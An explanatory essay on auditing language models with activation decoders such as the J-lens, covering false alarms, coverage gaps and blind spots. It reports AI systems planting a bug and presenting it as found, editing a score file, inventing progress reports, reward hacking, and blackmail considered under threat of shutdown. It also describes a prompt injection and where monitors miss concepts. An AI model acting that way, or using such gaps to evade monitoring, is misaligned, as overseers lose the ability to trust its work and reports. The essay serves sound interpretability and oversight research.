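Forty prompts are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate, since even zero hits in the baseline would be compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. The more serious problem is that the words were already common in the version trained only on the documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. Some of the signal may therefore come from text that linked code with deception. This would be a form of the topic reading in which the topic comes from the training material instead of the prompt. The baseline can't rule this out because it wasn't trained on the documents. A better comparison would be a model fine-tuned on as many documents about reward hacking, all of which described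 it as something that models refuse to do.

Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal, and safety training weakened it. These changes are better evidence that the words track the fault, because neither stage consisted of more documents about cheating. A similar doubt applies to the model that appeases reward models. Its training gave it both beliefs about biased reward models and a motive to exploit them, and either could produce the word "bias".

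Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the original paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues describe such readouts as signs of "deception and malicious intent" in intentionally misaligned models. That description is fair for a model already known to deceive, but the readouts alone don't justify it, since the same words appeared in a model that had so far only trained on documents about deception.

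Hits also accompanied actual wrongdoing when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one session, the model failed to find a bug in some code, decided to plant one and prepared to present it as one it had found. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before anything in its text suggested deception. In another session, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.

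These are clear cases of action, but they come from transcripts in which the model misbehaved. They show what a decoder can pick up when there is misbehavior to find, but not how often the same words appear when there is none. In a third session, the model quietly replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value, and "hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool had returned the wrong output. Gurnee and colleagues trace that word to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which had described tool calls as private.

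### Recognizing harm without intending it

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude two versions of a prompt in which a user says they have taken some Tylenol and all their pain is gone. The dose was 1,000 mg, which is standard, in one version and 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, in the other. They read the lens at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything. The readout included "safe" and "maximum" for the standard dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose.

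The obvious explanation is that the model has recognized a danger to the user. The corresponding base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, gave words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses. The pattern was similar across ten prompts in which users innocently described something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. If this is typical, training a model to look out for danger will also put more harmful words in its readouts, so a watch-list search will raise more false alarms on more careful assistants.

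"Fraud" can also appear in the readout because the model recognizes fraud in what it is reading. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated tester returned made-up search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The words "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" dominated the readout within those results. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model had spotted a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text, so "fraud" referred to the search results and not to the model's own behavior. But the model then ignored the results and reported interpretability progress that it had invented. A reviewer who took "fraud" as a sign of dishonesty would therefore have been right, but for the wrong reason.

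The researchers also found a sparse-autoencoder feature whose direction decodes to "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". It is active on hoax science papers, April Fools' articles and the blackmail scenario. When they suppressed it, the model called that scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. In this case, "fraud" comes from a feature that works like a detector of fabricated content, and suppressing it makes the model easier to fool.

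Recognising a harmful request doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse it either. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained small classifiers to separate harmful requests from benign ones, using the activations of seven open models at the last token of the prompt. The classifiers reached up to 99% accuracy, and the signal was often present even when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded. They call this a gap between recognition and enforcement. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether a model will refuse or comply just from seeing that it has registered a request as harmful.

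The harmful intent in that study is the user's, and Liu and colleagues say that a layer's success at separating the prompts is not evidence that the model causally recognizes intent. One of their illustrative pairs shows why. It sets a question about manufacturing illegal drugs against one about grilling salmon, and a classifier could tell these apart by subject without representing harm at all. (Another pair is much closer: two descriptions of three red-haired people in a living room, one sexualized and one not.)

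### Words that the prompt puts there

A harmful word can also appear because the prompt told the model to ignore the subject. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy out an unrelated sentence and varied what the prompt said about a concept such as citrus fruits. The concept almost never reached the top of the readout when the prompt didn't mention it, but it did on a substantial share of trials when the prompt told Claude to think about it. When the prompt told Claude to ignore the concept, the rate was much lower but still well above zero.

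Further tests suggest that naming a concept affects the readout more than the instruction does. In two of the three tasks, mentioning the concept without any instruction raised its level in the readout almost as much as asking the model to concentrate on it. Forbidding the thought ("do not think about X") left the concept at about the same level as a mention alone, and calling it irrelevant pushed it well below that level. So the model has some control over what appears, but no wording in these tests brought a named concept down to zero.

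This matters for deployed models because a system prompt often lists the things a model must not do. A rule against helping with fraud could put "fraud" in the readouts of a model that is following the rule. The experiments used concepts like fruits and arithmetic, so it is unknown how strong the effect would be for safety rules. A reviewer can still check how much the rule contributes to any given hit by deleting the rule and running the search again.

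### Concepts that are present but unused, or used to hold back

How often a concept appears in the readouts is a poor guide to what it does. Gurnee and colleagues extended the Spanish-passage experiment described earlier to eight passages and four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared at similar rates in all four kinds of task.

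Replacing the language's name in the model's activations with another language's name changed the answers to the naming task and the dependent questions on essentially every trial, but hardly affected the other tasks. For example, the model still detected a French sentence planted in a Spanish passage after the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. In the accounts example, "fraud" might likewise determine the model's answer if someone asked whether the invoice looked suspicious, without affecting what the model writes in the ledger.

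In a separate experiment, the researchers made Claude begin its answer by choosing whichever of two options it had previously preferred less. "BUT", in capitals, then appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for the option it had been made to choose. An objection in the readout was usually not followed by one in the text, and there is no obvious reason to expect threats in the readout to predict the text more reliably.

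A concept can even be present because the model needs it to avoid something. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one mentioning croissants and the Louvre. They then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to answer "France" when that was correct, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing some other country had a smaller effect. In later layers, removing "France" made the model less likely to say it under either instruction.

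If harmful concepts work in the same way, a model may need "blackmail" in its activations to avoid blackmail, and a hit in the earlier middle layers could be part of how it avoids it. A hit close to the output is a more direct sign of what the model is about to say.

### The blackmail test

The blackmail test described earlier shows all of these difficulties. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the executive's affair, the readouts contained "leverage", "scandal" and "black", which Gurnee and colleagues take to be the start of "blackmail". When it read the announcement of the shutdown, "threat", "survival" and "preservation" appeared. At the last position before the model's reply, the readout included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution".

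Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model noticing an opportunity for blackmail, seeing the shutdown as a threat to its existence and then considering coercion. That is plausible for "leverage", which fits the situation closely and appears next to "solution". "Murder" is harder to interpret because the list of words fits several explanations. It could be part of considering coercion, although nothing in the scenario suggests that the model could kill anyone. It might refer to the model's own deletion, since "death" and "destruction" had appeared at a timestamp showing that the shutdown was close. The readouts also contained "fictional", so "murder" might come from the kind of thriller that the emails resemble.

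The unmodified model attempted blackmail in 0 of 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the prompt. The published "murder" readout comes from a single transcript, so it doesn't show that the word appeared in all 180 runs. Runs of the same prompt differ only in the tokens the model samples after the prompt, so a readout from the prompt is the same in all 30. If only some of those runs ended in blackmail, a reviewer couldn't use that readout to identify which ones, and it could at most indicate that the prompt as a whole was risky.

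Gurnee and colleagues ran their causal test in this scenario on other words, such as "fake" and "fictional". They collected 28 tokens that clearly indicated that the situation was artificial, and removed them all together from the middle layers at every position.

| | Unmodified | 28 test-awareness tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model said it was being tested | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

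This is good evidence that the tokens together helped the model say it was in a test and helped keep it from blackmail. The evidence would be stronger if a third set of runs, with 28 unrelated tokens removed, showed that damage of this size doesn't cause blackmail by itself. The result doesn't show which of the 28 tokens mattered. In the remaining 167 runs, the model believed in the scenario more readily but still didn't attempt blackmail, usually because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation.

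The test doesn't show whether "murder" or "leverage" affected the model's behaviour, because neither word was removed. The 13 attempts make it more believable that the model had been considering coercion all along, but the evidence for that is its behaviour after the other words were removed. A direct test would have to remove "leverage" from the modified model, because the unmodified one made no attempts and the number couldn't fall. If the 13 attempts then disappeared, the word would have been contributing to the blackmail, and if they became more common, it would have been suppressing it.

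"Fake" was also on the list of deception words in the study of the coding model. In that study it was a symptom of a trained-in fault, but in the blackmail test it belonged to a group of words that made the model safer. A watch-list that includes "fake" would flag both cases in the same way.

### What to check after a hit

The easiest check is a matched harmless control, which takes only one more run. The Tylenol prompts are a good template because they change only the dose. For the accounts example, the reviewer would replace the falsified invoice with a genuine one and keep the request, the company and the audit. If "fraud" still appears at "adjusted", the subject matter is probably responsible, and the hit loses most of its value as evidence. If it disappears, the model is responding to the falsified invoice. But a genuine invoice also removes any opportunity to hide a false one, so this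 control can't distinguish a model that recognizes fraud from one that is considering or committing it. To assess a model's disposition, the reviewer also needs a matched model, such as an earlier version, and should check what else differs in their training.

If the hit survives, the reviewer should look at the neighbouring layers and positions. Gurnee and colleagues gave similar advice to an automated auditor that they equipped with the J-lens. They told it that single-layer noise happens, that an idea is more credible when it appears in several layers or at nearby tokens, and that it should look for families of related words instead of one exact term. "Fraud", "falsified" and "conceal" across eight layers and most of a sentence are much less likely to be an accident than "fraud" at one layer, surrounded by "audit" and "April". Persistence doesn't help to choose between the four readings,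 though, because each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a harmless topic will persist too. The position is more informative. A word that appears only while the model reads an email is more likely to be about the email than one that returns as the model begins its own reply.

A second decoder can then help with words that the J-lens garbles or leaves ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens, a variant with vectors for whole words. It gave "blackmail" at a point in the blackmail transcript where the J-lens gave "black". Another variant, the oracle lens, produces short phrases. On the same transcript, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it gave "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". These phrases identify a victim, but they don't show whether the model is planning blackmail or commenting on the chance of it.

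Agreement between decoders is stronger evidence when they work differently. The logit lens and the J-lens both use the model's output matrix, so they can make the same mistakes. A natural-language autoencoder is a more independent check. Gurnee and colleagues compared one with a simple J-lens score for silent test-awareness in transcripts of Opus 4.6. A position that the autoencoder had flagged scored higher than one it hadn't about 85% of the time, so the two methods agree fairly well overall but can still disagree in many individual cases. Autoencoders are also more likely to add details that aren't in the activation.

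When the second decoder finds nothing, the hit may still be real. For example, the logit lens showed neither "reward" nor "bias" in the model trained to appease reward models, even though the model certainly had that fault.

A causal test comes next, because it requires access to the model's weights and many repeated runs. The reviewer picks a behaviour in advance, such as whether the model leaves the false invoice out of the final ledger, and measures how often it happens with and without the concept. An honesty experiment in the same paper has a good control. The researchers had trained Haiku 4.5 to explain ethical principles when asked to reflect, which made it more honest about bugs that an agent had fabricated. Removing 176 ethics-related tokens raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25, so the removal doesn't make every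 model more dishonest.

If removing "fraud" makes the model hide the invoice less often, the concept was contributing to the harm. If the model hides the invoice more often, the concept was restraining it, and finding "fraud" in the readout was closer to a reassuring sign. No change is the least informative result, because these edits often fail even when the model uses the concept.

The last check is for the reviewer to reread the transcript, now knowing which word to start from and what kind of act to look for. In the session with the planted bug, a hit on "fake" at the word "add" points to a particular edit, and anyone can compare the code before and after to see whether the bug was already there. In the accounts example, the reviewer would compare the ledger before and after "adjusted". If the invoice is missing and the reply doesn't mention it, that is evidence of harm that anyone can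 verify without a decoder. If the invoice is still there and the reply points out the problem, the model did what the company should want by recognizing a fraud and reporting it.

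## Checking which concepts, layers and positions were searched

When a search finds a harmful word, a reviewer can look for the act it might refer to. If the search finds nothing, there is no word to investigate, so the reviewer has to check the search's *coverage*, which is the set of concepts, layers, token positions and prompts in which it could have found something. Finding nothing doesn't change the odds of harm outside that set.

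### Concepts and watch-lists

The J-lens scores single tokens, so a concept whose name spans several tokens appears in pieces, if at all. When Claude Opus 4.5 recognized planted search results as a prompt injection, "prompt" and "injection" were separate entries in the readout. A person reading the list will probably connect them, but a program searching for the whole phrase will find nothing, and one searching for "prompt" will also match many harmless readouts.

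Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 126 prompts that each required an unspoken concept of one to four tokens. The J-lens did well on one-token concepts but sharply worse as concepts got longer, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens, which has vectors for whole words, did about equally well at every length. But someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance (about 12,700 common words in this case), and a watch-list word outside that vocabulary can never produce a hit. The researchers also had to filter out a small set of words that kept appearing where they weren't relevant.

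A newer method doesn't rely on a fixed vocabulary. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", Llama 3.1 8B has to represent the concept of a black hole, but the J-lens shows only "black", ranked eighth. Their Concept Lens takes high-ranking tokens like this as possible first tokens and has the model complete them, using the original text as context. It then puts each candidate phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember the phrase and continues with a sentence about Paris. Subtracting a background average from the activations over that sentence gives a vector for the phrase. Finally, it ranks phrases and ordinary tokens together by how well they match the original activation.

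On 2,400 prompts for each of five open models, the right phrase reached the top ten at some middle layer 36.6% of the time when the J-lens supplied the first tokens, 54.5% when the R-lens variant supplied them, and 21.7% with the template lens. Even the best of these decoders missed the intended concept on nearly half of the prompts.

Many of the misses occurred because the phrase never became a candidate. When Gong and colleagues added it by hand, it reached the top ten on 80 to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. A reviewer who knows what they are looking for could therefore add a phrase such as "money laundering" to the candidates, but they would first need to find out how often it reaches the top ten in harmless text.

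A watch-list contains only the concepts its author thought of, so it can miss harmful ones even if the decoder can name everything. Few authors would have included "reward" or "bias", the words that exposed the model trained to appease reward models. Other languages are also easy to overlook. The readout inside the planted search results included the Chinese character for "fake", which an English watch-list would have missed if "fake" hadn't also appeared in English. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda describes Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean" that seem to activate when Qwen 3.6 27B processes ambiguous sentences.

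For the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues chose their 28 test-awareness tokens from those that had reached the top 20 on the six prompts. The list includes fragments such as "fak", "fict" and "hypoth", which people are unlikely to think of in advance. A reviewer could similarly read a sample of transcripts without a list, add whatever looks relevant to the list, and fix it before searching the rest. They could also run lists of different lengths, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* does with its groups of test-related words, to see how much the result depends on any one list.

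Some readouts contain nothing that a list could match. Gurnee and colleagues report that at some positions and layers they can't make sense of the top words. They don't know whether these words are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognize, and they haven't measured how common such readouts are. A reviewer should count these readouts separately. A readout of *invoice, April, total* at "adjusted" at least describes the text sensibly, but if the readout is a string of fragments, the reviewer can conclude very little from finding no match at that token.

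### The choice of decoder

A reviewer who used the logit lens instead of the J-lens would have missed the fault in that model. To compare decoders more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: multi-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations, rhyming poetry and typos. Each prompt requires the model to compute a known one-token concept that does not appear in the text and is not the predicted output.

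They read each prompt at one token position and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the top $k$ words at any layer. They repeated this for a range of $k$ and combined the results into one score per lens, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. It is trained to predict the next token, and in those two sets the researchers took readings at a full stop or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept being tested.

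On one multi-step question, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers go up. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea" lower down. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% depth onwards and pushes "Mars" down its ranking of tokens. The tuned lens is more likely than the logit lens to mislead a reviewer, because its readout is fluent and sensible and gives no sign that an intermediate step is missing.

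These scores rank the decoders, but they don't measure how often each would detect a harmful concept. The concepts tested were harmless steps towards an answer, and the researchers chose single-token ones, which suit all three lenses. Counting a concept as recovered at any layer also helps the logit lens, which works best in the late layers, and Nanda points out that an intermediate concept is probably still present there. A reviewer who can read only some layers might therefore see a larger difference between the decoders. Nanda thinks the J-lens will help suggest hypotheses in an audit, but he doesn't expect it to reliably flag everything important.

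### Layers that nobody can read yet

Switching between these three decoders doesn't help in roughly the first third of the layers, because none gives meaningful readouts there and no two give matching ones. None of the three would detect a harmful concept that was active only in those layers.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, because such concepts take several steps of processing to form. Or the content may be there in a form that the J-lens can't read, since the lens relies on an average relation to a distant final layer. In the early layers, the J-lens vectors for different words lie in a small part of the available space, which could make the words hard to tell apart.

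One experiment suggests that something in the model changes about a third of the way through its layers. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. The experiment didn't use the J-lens, so the lens can't have produced the change at that depth.

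But the early activations must have contained information about the countries to follow the blend. The R-lens can also find a concept in early layers where the J-lens doesn't, as the "Verona" example showed. The decoder therefore probably misses some concepts that are present in early layers. How many it misses is unknown, so a reviewer should record those layers as unread rather than clear of harmful concepts.

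The boundaries of the readable band also vary between models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* repeats the usual figure of 38 to 92% of depth, which comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues say the transition is more gradual in some models. Gong and colleagues located the band separately in each of their five models before running their tests, which takes more work but avoids assuming that every model is laid out like Claude.

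Skipping layers within the band can also cause a search to miss concepts. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 computes 21 and then 42 on the way to 49. In the J-lens, 21 reaches first place at about 71% depth, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers. All three rise in rank before reaching first place, so a search of a single layer might find them all with a loose rank threshold, but a strict threshold would find only the step the model had reached at that layer.

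### Positions and prompts

In the coding model, deception-related words were most common at the prefilled "I", which the researchers supplied as the first word of the reply. The signal was weaker at the colon after "Assistant" and in an average over the first 20 tokens the model wrote itself. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity. Averaging may also have diluted the signal, because a word that appears at only one of the 20 tokens adds just a twentieth of its count to the average.

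This "I" wasn't part of the model's natural output. A reviewer searching a deployed model's logs would find that token only where the model happened to begin its response with it, and would have to run the prompts again with the "I" added to read it for every prompt.

Neighbouring tokens can also carry different content. In one experiment, Claude copied out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits and working out $3^2 - 2$. The readout contained the fruit at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", and the answer to the calculation at "on". Across trials, when one task appeared in a token's top ten, the other also appeared there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. A reviewer who read only one token would therefore usually have missed at least one of the tasks.

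Skipping punctuation to save time could remove some of the most useful positions. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that most readouts from the oracle lens, which produces short phrases, look like guesses at the upcoming text. The readouts at full stops, line breaks and closing tags often read like comments on the situation. In the blackmail scenario, the readout at the timestamp of the email announcing the shutdown was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The researchers give examples but no rate, and the examples come from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. However, "panic" also appeared at a comma in the session with the planted bug.

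A search can cover every token of a transcript and still miss a harmful concept because the transcript comes from the wrong task. The coding model's fault didn't show in conversation, so a reviewer who tested it only there would have found no harmful concepts and seen no bad behaviour. Almost any prompt would have been enough to reveal the fault in the model that appeases reward models. A reviewer who doesn't know what the fault is can't tell in advance whether it shows on most prompts or only on certain tasks, so they have to include the tasks on which the harm could happen.

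### How many concepts are visible at once

Only a limited number of concepts can be read from an activation at once. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at each comma, counting a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at each comma, and that number stayed about the same as the list went on. At a single layer, only one or two were present.

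With a list of 80 related words, in this case animals, nearly all of them were in the readout after the model had read only the first few. This pattern is better understood as one concept, "animals", spread over many words than as a memory for 80 items. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The roughly 25 J-lens vectors active at once may therefore represent far fewer than 25 separate ideas.

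When the list changed category, words from the old category quickly disappeared from the readout. After eight animals, a single colour filled the readout with colours and displaced most of the animals. Words stayed for a long time when the category didn't change, so they disappeared because of the new subject rather than because more text had passed.

In the accounts example, a ledger could fill the top of a readout with "invoice", "payment", "balance" and related words, leaving "fraud" below the threshold. And if the model reads an incriminating email followed by one about the office party, a search at the end of the second email may find only the party. The model may still be able to use the first email, because a later token can retrieve information from any earlier one. But a reviewer who reads only the last token of the prompt, a common way to save computation, would miss the concept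 unless it reappeared there.

Word lists are an unusual kind of text, so the figure of six may not apply to a long email thread. Whatever the exact number, reading every token matters more when the text covers many subjects, and a search of only one layer can find the fewest concepts.

### An automated auditor that answered "No"

One of the tests in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how several of these gaps can combine. The researchers gave an automated investigator, an instance of Claude Opus 4.6, six transcripts produced by the same model and 18 claims about what the model had been representing internally. For each claim, the investigator could request the J-lens readout at any token before deciding whether the claim was true. A second language model scored each answer out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the quality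 of the evidence. The researchers tested each claim ten times.

| Transcript | Claims |
|---|---|
| An email assistant finds compromising information and declines to use it | 1 |
| The model writes a rhyming couplet | 4 |
| A rigged calculator returns 492 and the model reports the correct 491 | 4 |
| The model keeps deriving 24 but writes 48 | 3 |
| A user writes in English and the model answers in Russian | 3 |
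| A reward function pays for even numbers, and the model answers 42 when asked for an odd one | 3 |

Another investigator used a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) on the same claims. The two investigators scored about equally on the first four transcripts. On the last two, the J-lens investigator did much worse, scoring 6.0 against 9.9 on the Russian reply and 4.5 against 10.0 on the even number.

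In the Russian case, a user describes a sleepless night, with their mother asleep in the next room and a glass of vodka in front of them. One claim was that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The investigator found no Russian-specific words in the readouts at those early positions, only translations of general concepts into several languages, and concluded that "there are no Russian-specific representations before 'vodka'".

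The search couldn't support an answer that strong. The tool returned only the top 25 words at one layer, 71% of the way through the model, because the earlier NLA study had used that layer and the researchers wanted a fair comparison. The investigator therefore couldn't compare several layers, although its instructions advised it to. "Russian" might have been in the top 25 at another layer, or ranked 40th at this one. A more accurate answer would have been that no Russian-specific word reached the top 25 at this layer in the positions the investigator read.

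Alternatively, "No" may have been correct. The expected answers came from human analysis based on the NLA's reports, so the NLA investigator's near-perfect score largely measures agreement with its own tool. An NLA's two networks learn together, so the one that writes the description can invent details with no basis in the activation, as long as the other learns to use them. If the NLA invented the early Russian identity, the J-lens investigator lost points for a correct answer. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth comes from a potentially unreliable tool.

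The model's reply shows that it settled on Russian at some point, but not whether it did so before or after reading "vodka". A reviewer could replace "vodka" with "wine" and run the prompt again. If the model still answered in Russian, something else in the message must have been enough, which would favour the NLA's account. The reviewer could also read the other middle layers at the same early tokens with very little extra work. Until someone runs these checks, the gap between 6.0 and 9.9 measures how much the two tools' results differ and isn't an estimate of the J-lens's miss rate.

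In the even-number case, one claim was about whether the model registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The readouts included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the investigator called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive". This assessment scored low because the marking scheme required something more precise. But it was a better report of what the search had found than the flat "No", because it made clear that the question was still open.

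### A coverage statement

A reviewer can avoid the overconfident "No" by reporting the result together with what the search covered and left out. The statement below is for an invented audit. The company in the accounts example wants to know whether its bookkeeping model conceals fraud, and a reviewer searches 800 transcripts and finds no hits.

| Item | What the audit searched | What it left out |
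|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 800 ordinary requests in English to tidy accounts | Payroll, tax returns, other languages; no transcript is known to contain a false invoice |
| Concepts | 60 words and first tokens for fraud, forgery and concealment, in English and Chinese; the reviewer fixed the list after reading 50 other transcripts | Phrases such as "off the books", and anything those 50 transcripts didn't suggest |
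| Decoder | J-lens, fitted to this model on 1,000 texts | Most concepts of several tokens; the reviewer used no second decoder |
| Layers | Every layer from 35 to 90% depth, a band located on this model | The first 35% and the last 10% |
| Positions | Every token of the request, the attached files and the reply, including punctuation | The system prompt, and a prefilled "I" |
| Rank threshold | Top 25 | Concepts that related bookkeeping words pushed below rank 25 |
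| Unreadable readouts | 6% of those in the replies | Whatever they contained |
| Known cases | A watch-list word appeared in 14 of 20 extra texts with an obviously false invoice | Whether the model's own fraud would show up as readily as someone else's |

The result to report is then that no word on the list reached the top 25 between 35% and 90% depth in 800 English bookkeeping transcripts. The claim "The model does not conceal fraud" would also cover everything in the right-hand column.

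The last row makes the negative results more informative because it shows that this search, with these settings, can find the concept when the model recognizes it in a document. If none of the 20 extra texts had produced a hit, the reviewer would have had good reason to suspect the search rather than trust the 800 negative results.

Some of the gaps are easy to close. The reviewer could rerun the prompts with a prefilled "I", or add "off the books" as a candidate in a decoder that handles phrases. Checking the early layers will require a better decoder. The most serious gap in this audit is in the first row. If none of the 800 requests contained a false invoice, the model never had one to hide, and reading more layers of the same transcripts wouldn't change that. To close this gap, each of the next 100 transcripts should include a false invoice.

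## Harmful behaviour that may never appear as readable words

Suppose the reviewer in the bookkeeping audit closes every gap in the coverage statement, so that the new transcripts contain false invoices, the decoder can name any word or phrase, and the search reads every layer. The search could still miss a fraud if the model commits it without representing it in a form the decoder can read. That would be a *blind spot*, a kind of harm that a decoder never shows, however many transcripts a reviewer reads. The evidence that blind spots are possible comes from harmless tasks in which a model clearly uses information that its readouts don't name.

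### Information that the model uses without naming it

A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines must keep track of the current line's length so that it starts each new line at about the right column. Gurnee and colleagues gave eleven short passages of this kind to Claude and varied the task. In one version the model continued the passage, and in another it stated the number of characters in a line. In the last version it gave only the first letter of that number, so it needed the count but never had to write it. The researchers checked whether any number was among the top three words of the J-lens readout at each token. They also tried swapping every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties. The table shows the results for one passage.

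| Task | Model's output | Positions with a number in the readout | Output after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Breaks the line at about the right column | 0 | Same line break |
| State the count | 46 | 20 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | F | More than 20 | S |

The other passages showed the same pattern. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, but numbers almost never appeared in the readouts when it was only continuing the text.

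The exchange in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the readout contained no number and so there was very little to exchange. The correct line breaks are stronger evidence, because the model couldn't have placed them without having the line's length in some form. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that earlier research had found language models keeping such counts. They conclude that routine information stays out of the J-space until a task requires the model to report it or reason with it.

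Grammatical tense is similar. The word "past" never appeared in the readouts when Claude had to predict the next word of a passage set in the past, but it did appear when Claude had to say when the events took place. Gurnee and colleagues also tested British spelling, formality, tone and whether the next clause needed a plural verb. Claude's next word fitted the text every time (for example, it continued a British passage with "colour"), but the name of the property appeared at few positions or none.

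In a separate experiment, they measured tense directly with a linear probe built from the average difference between activations on past-tense and present-tense sentences. They then removed the probe's J-space component, so that it measured only what the J-lens couldn't read. On real past-tense sentences, the probe's reading rose by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's ranking of words.

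They also found the opposite mismatch. When they showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, "python" rose in the readout but the Python probe's output hardly changed. Anyone relying only on the readouts for these texts would have mistaken JavaScript for Python and missed the past tense.

Probes can detect information that the model never uses, but that is unlikely to explain the result for tense, because the model's next words were in the right tense. The model used the information even though the word was missing from the readout, which is the reverse of the Spanish-passage experiment, where the word was in the readout but didn't affect the continuation.

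### What survives when the J-space is suppressed

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed much of it. At every token position, they removed the part of the activation that lay along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left alone the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the suppression would disrupt its reasoning and not just block its answer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks, repeating the suppression over narrower and wider bands of layers.

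| Scores barely changed, even with the widest band | Scores fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | Trivia questions with no options to choose from |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarizing and translating |
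| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

Suppression harmed the model's performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer having to hold the intermediate steps in its J-space once it has written them down. If so, a reviewer who reads only the readouts of a model that reasons in writing may miss steps that the model has written in its text.

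Some tasks in the left column resemble tasks in which a model could do harm. Suppose a company uses a model to score job applications, and the model gives slightly lower scores to applicants with foreign names. This is a quick classification, much like judging whether a review is positive. A model could plausibly do it without "foreign" or "unfair" reaching its J-space, and it might not represent the scoring as unfair anywhere. A watch-list search would then find no harmful concept, even though applicants were being harmed.

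But a task that survives suppression may still use the J-space. The researchers removed only ten vectors at each position, and about 25 are typically active, so a concept the task needed could have remained. It is also hard to tell from a task's description whether suppression will affect it. Multiple-choice exam questions and trivia questions both test factual knowledge, but suppression affected only the trivia questions. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

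Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test that might help with such predictions. Many animals can learn to connect two events that overlap in time without being aware of the connection, but need awareness when the events are a second or two apart. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic adapted the idea for Claude using word lists in which the first word determined the last. For instance, a list that began with "violin" would always end with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at completing lists with longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

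If this result holds up, a backdoor whose trigger comes immediately before the harmful output may be harder to detect in the readouts than one whose trigger comes much earlier in the prompt.

### How much of the model is readable

The J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues made a second estimate with sparse autoencoders. They measured how sharply each feature's direction pointed towards a few particular words, and set aside features that mainly cause the model to output a specific next word. The share of the autoencoder's whole dictionary of features that passed their cut-off peaked at about 15%. Features that pointed to no particular words were mostly for bookkeeping, such as one for section headings in academic papers and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

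Neither number supports the conclusion that a J-lens search can't detect 85 to 90% of the harmful things a model might represent.

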